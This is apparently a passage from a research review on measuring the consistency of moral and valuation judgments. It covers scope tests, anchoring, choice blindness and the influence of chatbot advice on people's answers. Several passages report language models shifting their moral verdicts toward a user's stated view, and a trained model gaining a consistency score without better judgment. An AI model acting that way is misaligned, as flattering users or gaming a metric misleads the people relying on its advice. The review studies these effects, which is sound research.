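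Carson argues that the table combines two effects, sequence and scope. The fall from $123 to $14 is a sequence effect, and economic theory predicts that a good will be worth less to people who have already paid for others. The scope test compares the sums each group gave first, which were $136 for environmental services, $152 for disaster preparedness and $123 for rescue equipment. Disaster preparedness was worth more than rescue equipment, as it should be. Environmental services, supposedly the largest package, were worth less than disaster preparedness, but people who heard the words "environmental services" had little reason to think of earthquakes or rescue crews. The groups were also small, so the test could have detected only large differences.

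### The 1993 panel and later studies

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) needed rules for assessing damage from oil spills, so it asked a panel of experts whether surveys were reliable enough to use. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) concluded that well-conducted surveys could give courts a starting point. But the panel would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult".

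They argued that because nobody can check these valuations against real purchases, the answers should at least be consistent with each other. More of a good thing is usually better until a person has enough of it, and the value of an extra unit should not normally fall very abruptly. They rejected the within-person test because it could force people to give different answers without making the question more realistic. They did not say how large a response would be adequate.

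Carson searched for between-group tests and listed more than 30 studies in which people paid significantly more for the larger good, and a handful in which they did not. The goods included fewer road deaths, shorter waits for treatment and larger areas of protected forest. Chance is an unlikely explanation for these results. Carson's threshold allows a false positive in one test out of ten, so it would take about 300 studies of entirely insensitive people to produce 30 significant results, and many of the results were far beyond the threshold.

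The studies on the list show that insensitivity is avoidable, but not that the responses were large. In one of these studies, Schkade and Payne asked 87 people to think aloud while answering the questionnaire about oil ponds. They found no significant effect of the number of birds, but Carson reanalysed their data with a more powerful test and found one. Without the two highest answers, mean payments rise from $54 to $62 to $88 as the number of birds increases a hundredfold. This counts as a pass, although the elasticity is only 0.11.

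Carson's count ends in the mid-1990s. In a 2010 review of the field, Boyle wrote that sensitivity to scope was still difficult to show. By then many researchers had moved to choice experiments, in which participants compare several levels of a good. Boyle cites one comparison in which this format produced more sensitivity than a contingent valuation survey.

### Lives saved and lives at risk

Psychologists have found a similar pattern in judgments about human lives. They compare it with perception, where a candle is obvious in a dark room but barely noticeable in a bright one. In many experiments, the perceived strength of a stimulus follows a power function,

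perceived strength = k × (actual strength)^β,

where β is the elasticity. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call the equivalent effect for lives psychophysical numbing. They cite a study of how people judge death tolls from wars, in which β was 0.32. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as bad. When the same tolls appeared as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, so the choice of unit can turn a very insensitive participant into an almost perfectly proportional one.

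Their own three experiments tested something slightly different from scope sensitivity. In the first two, they kept the number of lives saved the same and varied the number at risk. They assumed that "a life is a life", so the number at risk should not matter.

In the first experiment, 54 students compared ways to spend a government's money. One option would save 4,500 refugees from cholera by providing clean water to a camp of either 11,000 or 250,000 people. Students favoured this option more when the camp was small. Asked directly, 44% said it was better to save the 4,500 in the smaller camp, 14% preferred the larger camp and 42% had no preference.

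In the second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a camp a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the plane's benefit at 6.5 out of 8 for small camps and 4.5 for large ones, and would send it to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in a small camp.

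Some students may have had practical reasons for marking down large camps, such as a greater risk of reinfection in a crowded camp. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think this explains little. Such worries should have been strongest for large camps with hardly any clean water, but students marked down large camps just as much when the camps already had most of the water they needed.

In the third experiment, 165 students said how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. The disease killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. 65% of the students required more lives for more common diseases, and their median answers were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. The elasticity of their answers with respect to the death toll was therefore about 0.8, close to the 1 that requiring a fixed percentage would give. Another 28% required the same number every time, and their median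 was only 100.

The same students then ranked three treatments listed on one page with the number of lives each would save. Most put the treatment that saved the most lives first, and only 16% ranked consistently by the percentage saved. Numbing therefore depends partly on the format. A student who required a treatment to save 100,000 lives for one disease but 9,000 for another could still prefer to save the larger number when the numbers were easy to compare.

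More recently, *Valuing life* (Slovic, 2024) describes the same pattern, in which people protect a single life vigorously when it is the only one at risk but value it less when it is one of many in a larger tragedy. According to *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, compassion sometimes decreases as the number of victims grows, which would make the elasticity negative. An article from the British Academy suggests that people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have heard of. Most fatal events kill few people, so going from two to ten deaths changes an event's rank far more than going from 10,002 to 10,010.

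### Why valuations stay flat

Researchers disagree about what a failed scope test shows. Kahneman and Knetsch propose that people pay mainly to feel that they have helped, an explanation often called the warm glow. The means for 2,000 and 200,000 birds would fit a fixed payment of about $80 for helping at all, plus four cents for every thousand birds. Arrow and colleagues mention another reason to suspect a warm glow: as with charitable giving, many people in these surveys offer nothing and the rest offer a sizeable sum. *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* (1993) reports that the average amounts people would pay to address 16 threats closely matched simple ratings of how important the threats were.

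Carson replies that economists have no reason to discount a payment because of its motive, as long as the person would really make it. Carson also notes that warm-glow theory concerned voluntary gifts, whereas many surveys ask about taxes, which people pay anonymously. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit the warm-glow explanation. They favour prominence, the tendency to give most weight to the feature that stands out. In a question about saving birds, that feature may be the kind of good rather than the amount.

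Participants may also doubt that a large programme would work. In a survey about preserving horse farms in Kentucky, people valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they found complete success implausible. Such doubt could reduce any elasticity, but it cannot by itself explain the bird study. To produce its results, people who valued birds in proportion to their number and were certain that the nets would save 2,000 would have to give the nets about a 1% chance of saving 200,000.

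In the bird study, the mean payments imply that the first 2,000 birds are worth four cents each to a household and the other 198,000 about a thousandth as much each. It is reasonable to value additional units of many goods less, as a town gains less from its tenth park than from its first, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see how consistent preferences could produce so steep a fall. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species has no reason to value the additional birds, but should not pay $80 for the first 2,000 either.

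A limited budget can make people's answers level off even when they value each additional unit equally. Someone who thinks each patient is worth $5 but can spare only $50 will pay $5 for one patient, $50 for ten and $50 for a hundred. The elasticity is 1 between one and ten patients and 0 between ten and a hundred. Researchers can check for this by including much smaller quantities, or by asking people to trade lives for lives instead of money. In the war dilemma described earlier, for example, people sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers. Baron and Greene's experiments generally did not support the budget explanation either.

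The question may be too vague. Carson describes a survey about warning anglers of toxic chemicals in fish. A pilot version found no difference in how people valued a partial and a complete programme, but a clearer version did find one. This supports Carson's view that careful design solves the problem. However, if researchers revise a questionnaire until it passes a scope test, passing is weaker evidence that people had a valuation in mind.

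Critics consider these explanations too generous. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, argues that problems of scope and embedding are probably the hardest to solve, because many participants have no stable preferences and invent their answers. On this view, a higher payment for a larger good is little evidence of stable preferences, since a person who invents $50 for one programme can invent $60 for a bigger one. Only adding-up tests would show that the answers were invented. Hausman concludes that these surveys should carry no weight in public decisions until researchers solve the problems.

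Defenders of survey valuations have evidence that the answers track something real. Carson cites a comparison of these valuations with estimates from people's actual behaviour, such as what they spend on travel to a park. Across 616 comparisons, the correlation between the two was between 0.83 and 0.98. Survey valuations also range from less than a dollar for a plan to manage one species of fish to $5,000 for an arthritis treatment, so people do not offer the same sum for everything. In *From Hopeless to Curious?*, Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) reply to Hausman that the debate is still open.

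This evidence makes it hard to believe that people invented all the answers. But it mostly concerns differences between kinds of goods, and the comparisons with behaviour can't include goods that people value without using. Someone could sensibly value an arthritis treatment more than a fishing plan and still ignore whether a programme saves 2,000 birds or 200,000.

### Moral views that score as insensitive

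Scope sensitivity depends more on moral theory than the other measures do. A scope test relies on the assumption that the amount at stake is a reason to change a view, which some moral views deny. A retest requires only the assumption that a view should not change without a reason.

The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that someone who can save either one stranger or five others is not obliged to save the five just because there are more of them. Taurek would toss a coin, giving each person an equal chance to live. Someone who tosses a coin whether the larger group has five, 50 or 500 people has an elasticity of 0 but has not contradicted themselves.

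People who refuse a trade outright also score as insensitive. A participant with what Bartels calls a protected value may reject killing one person whether it would save five people or 500. In payment surveys, a refusal often appears as $0. Arrow and colleagues point out that some people refuse to pay because they think the oil company should. If a participant answers $0 for two different numbers of birds, they appear indifferent to the birds, although they may care about them a great deal.

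A third consistent view is that each household owes a fixed fair share to any worthwhile public programme. Someone who holds this view might offer $25 whether the programme saves ten people or a thousand. They can still agree that the larger programme does far more good, because their offer reflects what they think they owe rather than how much they value the benefit.

People who think numbers matter do not have to aim for an elasticity of 1 either. *Normative scales* describes two defensible ways to value lives. One treats every life equally, so that value rises in proportion to the number of lives. The other treats large losses as disproportionately serious because they threaten a community's survival, which implies an elasticity above 1.

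### How much sensitivity is enough

Most of these views are compatible with testing whether valuations move in the expected direction as the number increases, provided the researcher first asks participants whether the number should matter. A participant who says that every additional life saved makes a programme better should not value a programme less when it saves more lives and is otherwise identical. For a participant who says the number is irrelevant, constant valuations are consistent and rising ones need explaining. A single small change may be noise, so the researcher needs to repeat identical questions to measure how much a participant's answers normally vary.

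It is harder to judge whether the response is large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) proposed criteria for an adequate difference, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016) responded with a critique in *On the adequacy of scope test results*. Statistical significance doesn't establish adequacy, because a large enough sample will make an elasticity of 0.02 significant. Requiring values to rise in strict proportion to scope is too demanding, because each additional unit can be worth less and budgets are limited.

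A workable minimum is that answers should change with scope by more than noise, and participants should be able to accept what their answers imply. For example, a researcher could tell a participant that their answers value the first 2,000 birds at four cents each and the rest at almost nothing. The participant can keep the answers if they have a reason, such as a limited budget or a view about fair shares. If they are surprised and want to change the answers, they probably overlooked the number of birds. The researcher should set the smallest acceptable elasticity before collecting the data, and apply it only to participants who agree that the amount matters and report no limit on what they can pay.

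### Multiplication without valuation

Researchers can raise scope sensitivity by showing the quantities side by side. A participant who sees programmes for 10, 100 and 1,000 patients can tell that the researcher expects three different answers. Therefore, as with reworded cases, a before-and-after study should use the same layout in both sessions.

A participant can get a perfect score by choosing an arbitrary price per patient and multiplying. At $2 per patient, the answers for 10, 100 and 1,000 patients are $20, $200 and $2,000, which gives an elasticity of 1. The elasticity would also be 1 at two cents or $200 per patient, because the formula uses only the ratio of the answers. The result would be the same if a chatbot suggested the price and offered to do the arithmetic.

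A participant who only multiplies also passes the simplest adding-up test, since $20 for ten patients and $20 for ten more make $40 for 20. A better check is to include a quantity at which more stops being better, like the third rise in Mono Lake. Someone who thinks about the outcome will stop increasing their answer there, but someone who only multiplies will keep going. Researchers can also ask for the first value again in a later session, without showing the other quantities. If the price per patient has changed from $2 to $40 but each set of answers is proportional, the participant has applied a rule consistently without having a stable view of what a patient's treatment is worth.

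## How high scores arise without better moral judgment

Multiplying every quantity by an arbitrary price raises a participant's score on only one measure. Other ways of getting a high score work on several measures at once, so a participant's scores can all improve after a period of reflection even if their judgment does not.

### One crude rule

Suppose a participant always favours the younger patient and ignores everything else. If no two patients are the same age, this participant gets the best possible result on almost every test:

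| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retest | 100% response stability | The same patient is younger each time |
| Rewording | 100% paraphrase invariance | New wording does not alter anyone's age |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Ages form a ranking |
| Graded trade-offs | No GARP violations | The younger group always gets the whole budget |
| Choice, then rating | No reversals | The younger patient also gets the higher rating |
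| Choice, then matching | No reversals | The participant can enter an enormous number of years for the older patient |
| Scope | No sensitivity | One patient aged 30 comes before a hundred aged 31 |

Only the scope test can reveal that a participant is following the rule, and a participant can pass that test too by adding a fixed price per patient. Comparing scores with chance doesn't help, because someone who follows a rule easily scores above chance.

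A chatbot could raise a person's consistency score by accident. A person who has a fixed ranking of seven patients but errs on 10% of choices will change their answer on 18% of repeated items and have a 78% chance of at least one cycle. If the chatbot suggests going by age and the person agrees, both figures fall to zero, but the person may just have stopped reading the rest of the description. A milder version of this may explain why participants whose kidney choices reflected few features were more stable.

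A researcher can find people who follow a rule by counting how many of their choices a single feature predicts. Someone who weighs several features might choose the younger patient 70% of the time, but the chance that they would do so on all 20 items is less than one in a thousand.

A participant who always favours the younger patient is not necessarily careless. Some people do so on principle, because older patients have already had more years of life. Extreme items help to distinguish principle from carelessness. If one patient is 39 and would gain a month, and the other is 40 and would gain 20 years, most people who favour the young on principle would probably make an exception. A participant who does not make one can explain why. Pairs of patients of the same age also help, because the age rule gives no answer for them. Someone who has thought about dependents and waiting time should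 still answer these items consistently, while someone who looked only at age will have to guess or invent a second rule.

### Early answers that fix later ones

People can also become consistent by treating their first answer as a precedent, even if that answer was arbitrary. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, demonstrated this with 55 business students and six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, they asked whether the student would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of the student's social security number, and then asked the most the student would pay. Either answer could determine whether the student actually bought one of the products.

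Students whose numbers were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. In each fifth, the average offer for the keyboard was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the average offer for the trackball.

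Ariely and colleagues use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for valuations that start from an arbitrary price but stay consistent with one another. In their explanation, people often have a range of acceptable prices rather than one price. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If they happen to accept the average bottle at $25, they must then price the rare one above $25 to be consistent. Similarly, a person who remembers every earlier choice and accepts transitivity will never produce a cycle, so a perfect transitivity score may reflect only a good memory.

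Unfamiliarity with the products does not explain the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Both groups later named the smallest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the first group and 60 cents in the second. Experience with the sound did not weaken the effect.

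Wine and noise have little to do with morality, but Ariely and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same effect on payments for public goods. People offered to pay more when the opening question named a higher sum. A question such as "Would you pay $40 in extra tax to treat one more patient?" could therefore influence all the later valuations, while their order and scope elasticity still look sensible.

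Retesting participants will not reveal an arbitrary starting point if they remember the price they gave. Researchers need to vary the starting point instead, by assigning opening sums at random and beginning each person's second session with a different item. If all the valuations rise and fall with the opening sum, only the ratios between them are evidence of what participants value.

The general principles people endorse can depend on their earlier answers too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some scenarios concerned the difference between harming someone as a means and as a side effect, and others the difference between acting and failing to act. Order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. It also substantially influenced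 which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

The trolley cases show how a participant could score high on consistency without better moral judgment. People who judge Push before Switch are more likely to give both the same rating. Suppose a researcher then asks whether it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Only "no" fits the two equal ratings. If the participant gives that answer, their principle and judgments will agree, but the order of the cases will have influenced both.

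Adjusting principles and judgments about cases to fit each other is a respectable method, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But the fit is weak evidence for a principle if participants would have judged the cases differently had the questions come in another order. Researchers can check for this by asking half of the participants about principles before showing them any cases. They can also test whether a principle that someone endorses in one session predicts their judgments of new cases in another.

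People will even defend answers they never gave. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers then asked them to turn back to the first page, read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. By then, a slip of paper had come off that page and stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale surveillance of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

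Participants noticed slightly fewer than half of the reversed statements, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of their original view. People were more likely to notice a reversal when their original rating was stronger, but they still missed 31% of reversals when that rating was at the very end of the scale.

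This effect, known as choice blindness, means that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled view. It does not prove that the participants had no views, since some may have trusted the mark on the page more than their memory and assumed that they had misread the statement. Accepting a false record may also change what people prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people sometimes show a stronger preference for the swapped-in option immediately afterwards.

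A study that reminds participants of their earlier answers partly measures how readily they accept the reminder. The simplest precaution is to withhold those answers until the retest is over. Researchers who want to measure the effect can alter a few reminders and explain this to participants afterwards. Participants who depend on the reminders will tend to follow the altered ones too.

### Consistency from an AI assistant

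Participants who consult a language model can take their answers from it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. On a 100-point scale, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 to 15 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher made no significant difference.

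In the second experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma before and after talking to a chatbot. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to give useless advice during the conversation. It told one person whose teammates were not doing their share to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. Its later advice on the dilemma was still about as persuasive as advice from the chatbot the other half used. Ratings changed by an average of 18.5 points, counting movement in either direction. Every participant received advice, so part of that change is probably ordinary retest noise.

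A third experiment compared advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, although absurd ones may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice that seems good enough. If so, a participant's answers after a chat may be consistent because the assistant's advice was consistent.

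Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, measured the effect of advice on the stability of decisions. In one experiment, 356 people made a decision about each of four dilemmas, read two sentences of advice that either supported or opposed it, and then decided again. Wolff's statistical model gives these estimates for the everyday dilemmas:

| First decision | Kept after supporting advice | Kept after opposing advice |
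|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 93% | 76% |
| Altruistic | 97% | 95% |

The same selfish decisions would therefore look stable or unstable depending on what the adviser recommended. Wolff did not include a group without advice, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point gap comes from supportive advice and how much from opposing advice. Across all four dilemmas, participants who received opposing advice switched 13.1% of the time when it was labeled as coming from ChatGPT and 16.7% of the time when it was labeled as coming from another person. The difference was not statistically significant.

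Participants can also influence the assistant, which then influences them in return. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas. When the simulated user said at the start which action they favoured, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro shifted their final judgments towards the user's view by an average of 2% to 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not shift significantly. The models also changed their arguments and were more likely to use language that justified the user's preference.

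Those shifts are small on average, though individual ones reached 75% of the scale. When a shift occurs, a participant who leans towards Patient A for no particular reason will hear better arguments for A than for B. If the participant remembers these arguments in the next session, a leaning that began by chance will look like a settled view. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the participant's first answer from the assistant.

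Two sessions with the same assistant can raise a participant's agreement with themselves even if it never learns what they think. Suppose a participant finds an item so close that they would toss a coin each time. Without help, their two answers agree half the time. Now suppose the assistant recommends Patient A in both sessions, and the participant follows it with probability d and otherwise tosses the coin. Their answers then agree with probability

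(1 + d²) / 2.

Agreement rises to 62.5% if d is 50% and to 82% if d is 80%. If d is 13%, the rate at which Wolff's participants gave in to opposing AI advice, agreement is only 51%, so occasional deference hardly raises it. But those participants had already made a decision, and people without a view may defer more often. Deference also has a larger effect when it occurs on the same items each time. Someone who always follows the assistant on a quarter of the close calls and answers the rest at random also reaches 62.5%.

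The same assistant also makes participants agree more with each other, which gives researchers a way to detect its influence. Two people who toss coins and consult this assistant will agree with probability (1 + d²) / 2, the same probability that one person's answers will match across two sessions. If people instead come to understand their own separate values better, agreement should rise mainly between each person's own sessions.

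This check is not conclusive, because good reflection might lead many people to the same answer. A stronger test is to give some participants a different assistant in the second session, or one instructed to argue for the other option. Retesting people without an assistant is useful but not enough, because the shifts that Teng and colleagues found lasted two weeks.

### Consistency as a training target

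Developers can train a language model until its consistency score is high. A measure often becomes less informative once people optimize for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The clearest example for moral consistency is a Google DeepMind experiment in which the score rose as a by-product of training for something else.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, wanted to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and had a small model, Gemma-4 4B, argue about each from the standpoint of several ethical theories. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared them in pairs, and training rewarded the answers that won. The researchers then tested the model on moral questions from other sources:

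| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator of a personal conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts a user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had learned to sound decisive. Its answers contained more words like "must" and "should", and the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Flips fell by more than half, but none of the other results showed a clear improvement in judgment. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model pushed to reach a verdict uses the easiest premise available, the one in the user's question.

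Flips were also easy to reduce without training. Putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt cut them to 2.1%, but the untrained model then accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. Even four arbitrary examples cut flips to 4.3%. The trained model also became less consistent on another task. When it had to say which of two arguments was better, swapping their order changed its answer 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

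The experiment used one small model and trained it once in each configuration, though two variants of the training produced the same pattern. Choosing the moral of a fable is also closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgment. The narrator test is more relevant, but it is another test of consistency, because a model fails by siding with whichever party to a conflict tells the story. The training therefore improved one kind of consistency and barely changed another, which a researcher who measured only flips would have missed.

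Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) argue in *Incoherent by Design?* that a model must be able to hold a coherent position before anyone can align it with human values, and they call for methods to enforce coherence. They tested three small models on four scenarios, with questions written to suggest deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (by outcomes) or virtue ethics (by the character the acts express). Each model answered three questions for each theory in each scenario. The researchers translated the answers into formal logic and counted the pairs that conflicted.

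The results for individual scenarios add up to conflicts in nine of 36 pairs for deontology, seven for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. The highest rate, 78%, is seven of nine pairs. All nine concern a dying woman with dementia who keeps asking for her late husband, and whose child tells her he is at the shops.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency, because the questions were not paraphrases of one another. One described the lie as a violation of a universal duty to tell the truth. Another described telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both ended by asking whether "this" was morally correct, so a model that approved of the lie could consistently answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The logical comparison was also strict. In one example, the first answer made the right choice depend on motives and consequences,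 and the second made it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues treat these answers as inconsistent, although one person could easily believe both.

If developers trained a model to reduce such conflicts, it could succeed by becoming vague, since a model that calls every dilemma complex and recommends nothing will rarely contradict itself. Similarly, a chatbot tuned to raise its users' consistency scores could do so quickly by suggesting a simple rule, such as one based on age. Developers can detect these shortcuts by keeping some tests out of training, especially tests of a different kind. They also need to report how often the model or person commits to an answer, and to include pairs of cases that deserve different answers.

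### What contradictions still reveal

Contradictory answers cannot all be right, so a low score shows that some answers are wrong, even though a high score is easy to obtain. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its verdict for an irrelevant reason to one that says 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. In both cases, a reader can tell from the answers alone that something has gone wrong, without reading the model's reasoning.

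Suppose each item has one right answer, which is the same for both of its versions. A participant who gives opposite answers to the two versions must be wrong on one of them. If a participant flips on a fraction f of pairs, at least f/2 of their answers are wrong, so their accuracy cannot exceed 1 − f/2. Someone who flips on 40% of pairs is right at most 80% of the time. A participant who never flips, however, could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

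This reasoning does not apply to items where both answers are acceptable. The 14.3% flip rate in the DeepMind experiment comes from scenarios chosen because they were ambiguous, so some of those flips may not have been errors.

Whether removing a contradiction is progress depends on which answer the person gives up. Suppose one of two conflicting answers is right, and let q be the probability that the person keeps that one and changes the other. Before the change, 50% of the answers are right. Afterwards, both are right with probability q and both are wrong otherwise, so the expected share of right answers is q. If the person chooses by tossing a coin, q is 50% and they gain nothing on average, although their consistency score becomes perfect. If q is 80%, the expected share rises to 80%.

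Reflection may do better than tossing a coin, because noticing a conflict gives people a reason to think again. Deferring to a wise adviser could also produce a high q, but Landes and colleagues object that people who defer do not develop their own moral understanding. Deference also defeats the purpose of a value-elicitation study, because the researcher records the adviser's opinion instead of the participant's values.

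Researchers can look for the difference between a higher score and better moral judgment by asking participants which answer they gave up and why, and then giving them new cases to judge without an assistant. Someone who now thinks waiting time should count for more should apply this view to patients they have not seen before, and should be able to describe a case in which waiting time would not matter.

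## Using several measures in one study

Shortcuts that raise one consistency score often leave another unchanged, so using several measures can identify participants whom a single measure would misjudge. Researchers often already have the data to run several checks but rarely report doing so. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed checked experiments in which participants chose between options that differed in several features. In 51 studies, the data allowed at least two of six tests, and participants failed the stability test most often.

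The last column of this table gives a rough minimum for comparing groups. A useful score for one person takes far more items.

| Measure | What varies | Chance benchmark | Cause it detects best | Main blind spot | Items per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest within a session | Minutes | 50% agreement | Slips and close calls | Shortcuts and memory | 20, each asked twice |
| Retest between sessions | Days or weeks | 50% agreement | Changes of view | Why the view changed | The same 20 |
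| Paraphrase invariance | Wording | 50% agreement | Sensitivity to wording | Rules that ignore most of the text | 20 reworded, plus 20 exact repeats |
| Transitivity | Pairs from one set | 25% of triples cyclic | Priorities that depend on the pair | Any single ranking, however crude | 10 pairs (5 options) or 21 (7 options) |
| Graded trade-offs (GARP) | Exchange rate and budget | Nearly all random responders fail | Exchange rates that drift | Extreme answers always pass | 20 sets with crossing budget lines |
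| Preference reversals | Method of asking | 50% of pairs, equally in both directions | Values formed during the task | Answers copied from an earlier format | 10 to 20 pairs in each format |
| Scope sensitivity | Amount at stake | Elasticity of 0 | Neglect of quantity | Multiplying by an arbitrary price | 3 amounts, spanning a hundredfold range |

### Four imagined participants

Suppose four people take all these tests. The coin-tosser answers at random. The rule-follower always favours the younger patient. The weigher considers several features and errs on 10% of answers, whatever the format. The reviser never errs, but between the two sessions decides that waiting time should count for more, which reverses 30% of their answers.

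| Expected result | Coin-tosser | Rule-follower | Weigher | Reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within a session | 50% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Agreement between sessions | 50% | 100% | 82% | 70% |
| Same answer after rewording | 50% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Cyclic triples in one session | 25% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Chance of passing GARP | About 0% | 100% | About 27% | 100% |
| Reversals between formats in one session | 50% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
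| Scope elasticity | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The elasticity of 0.6 is an assumption about what the weigher and the reviser value. The weigher's GARP figure is for 21 scenarios like those in the war dilemma, where 39% of single random mistakes caused no violation. If each mistake independently has a 39% chance of causing no violation, the weigher passes with probability (1 − 0.1 × 0.61)²¹, or 27%.

No row ranks the four sensibly. The rule-follower comes first or ties for first on every measure except scope elasticity. On agreement between sessions, the reviser, who reconsidered once and was otherwise perfectly steady, ranks below the weigher. Scope elasticity ranks the weigher and the reviser highest but does not distinguish the rule-follower from the coin-tosser. Averaging the first three rows does not help either, since the means are 100% for the rule-follower, 90% for the reviser, 82% for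 the weigher and 50% for the coin-tosser.

The pattern across rows does separate them. Only the coin-tosser is at chance on every measure. Only the reviser's choices agree perfectly within a session but not between sessions, and the formula for changed preferences gives c = 0.30 for the reviser and 0 for the weigher. The rule-follower is perfectly consistent but does not respond to numbers. Counting how many of the rule-follower's choices can be predicted from age alone would confirm the diagnosis.

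If a researcher used choice in one session and matching in the next, up to 30% of the reviser's rankings would reverse, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the reversals to the change of format. Half the participants should therefore do the two formats in the opposite order.

Real participants are harder to classify. In *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics?*, MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have no standard for how many failed tests make a participant's data unacceptable. They used a statistical model to find groups of people with similar patterns of choice, including people who decided by one feature. For a participant to have a 50% chance of belonging to one of these single-feature groups, the feature had to predict 8 to 10 of their choices, depending on which feature it was. They recommend investigating a failed test as an unexpected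 response, because a simplifying rule and a strong preference can produce the same answers.

### How precise one person's score is

The percentages for the four participants are long-run averages. On 20 repeated items, the standard error of the weigher's agreement score is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 20) = 0.086,

or 8.6 percentage points. The weigher has a 14% chance of scoring 70% or lower, which is the reviser's expected score between sessions, and a 10% chance of scoring 95% or higher. A before-and-after comparison is less precise still, because both scores contain error. The standard error of the change is about 12 points, so a rise from 75% to 95% could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error of a single score to three points would take about 160 repeated items.

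Averaging over 200 people like the weigher reduces the standard error from 8.6 points to 0.6. Real people also differ in their true agreement rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of eight points, the standard error is about 0.8 points for a group's average and about 1.2 for the difference between two groups of 200. Such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a little over three points. It can therefore show whether a chatbot made a group more consistent, but not which members improved.

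### The reliability paradox

Psychologists have met the same problem with some of their best-established effects. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word spells a different colour. Almost every attempt to reproduce this effect succeeds. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave 154 students several tasks of this kind twice, about three weeks apart. To measure how consistently each task ranked people, they used the intraclass correlation:

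between-person variance / (between-person variance + error variance + variance between sessions).

The intraclass correlation was 0.60 and 0.66 for the Stroop effect in two groups of students. In another task, the students saw large letters made up of small ones and recognized the large letters faster than the small ones. This effect was highly robust, but its intraclass correlation was 0.

An effect can be a poor measure of individuals for the same reason that it is easy to reproduce. If nearly everyone shows the effect to the same degree, even a small experiment will find it, but there is little difference between people to measure. Variation between people raises the intraclass correlation but adds noise to a test of the average effect.

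Consistency scores don't reliably distinguish people if most people are about equally consistent. Suppose true agreement rates average 82%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. With 20 items, the intraclass correlation is only about 0.26, and it would take about 175 items to reach 0.75. If the standard deviation is ten points, the correlation with 20 items is about 0.59, and about 40 items are enough to reach 0.75.

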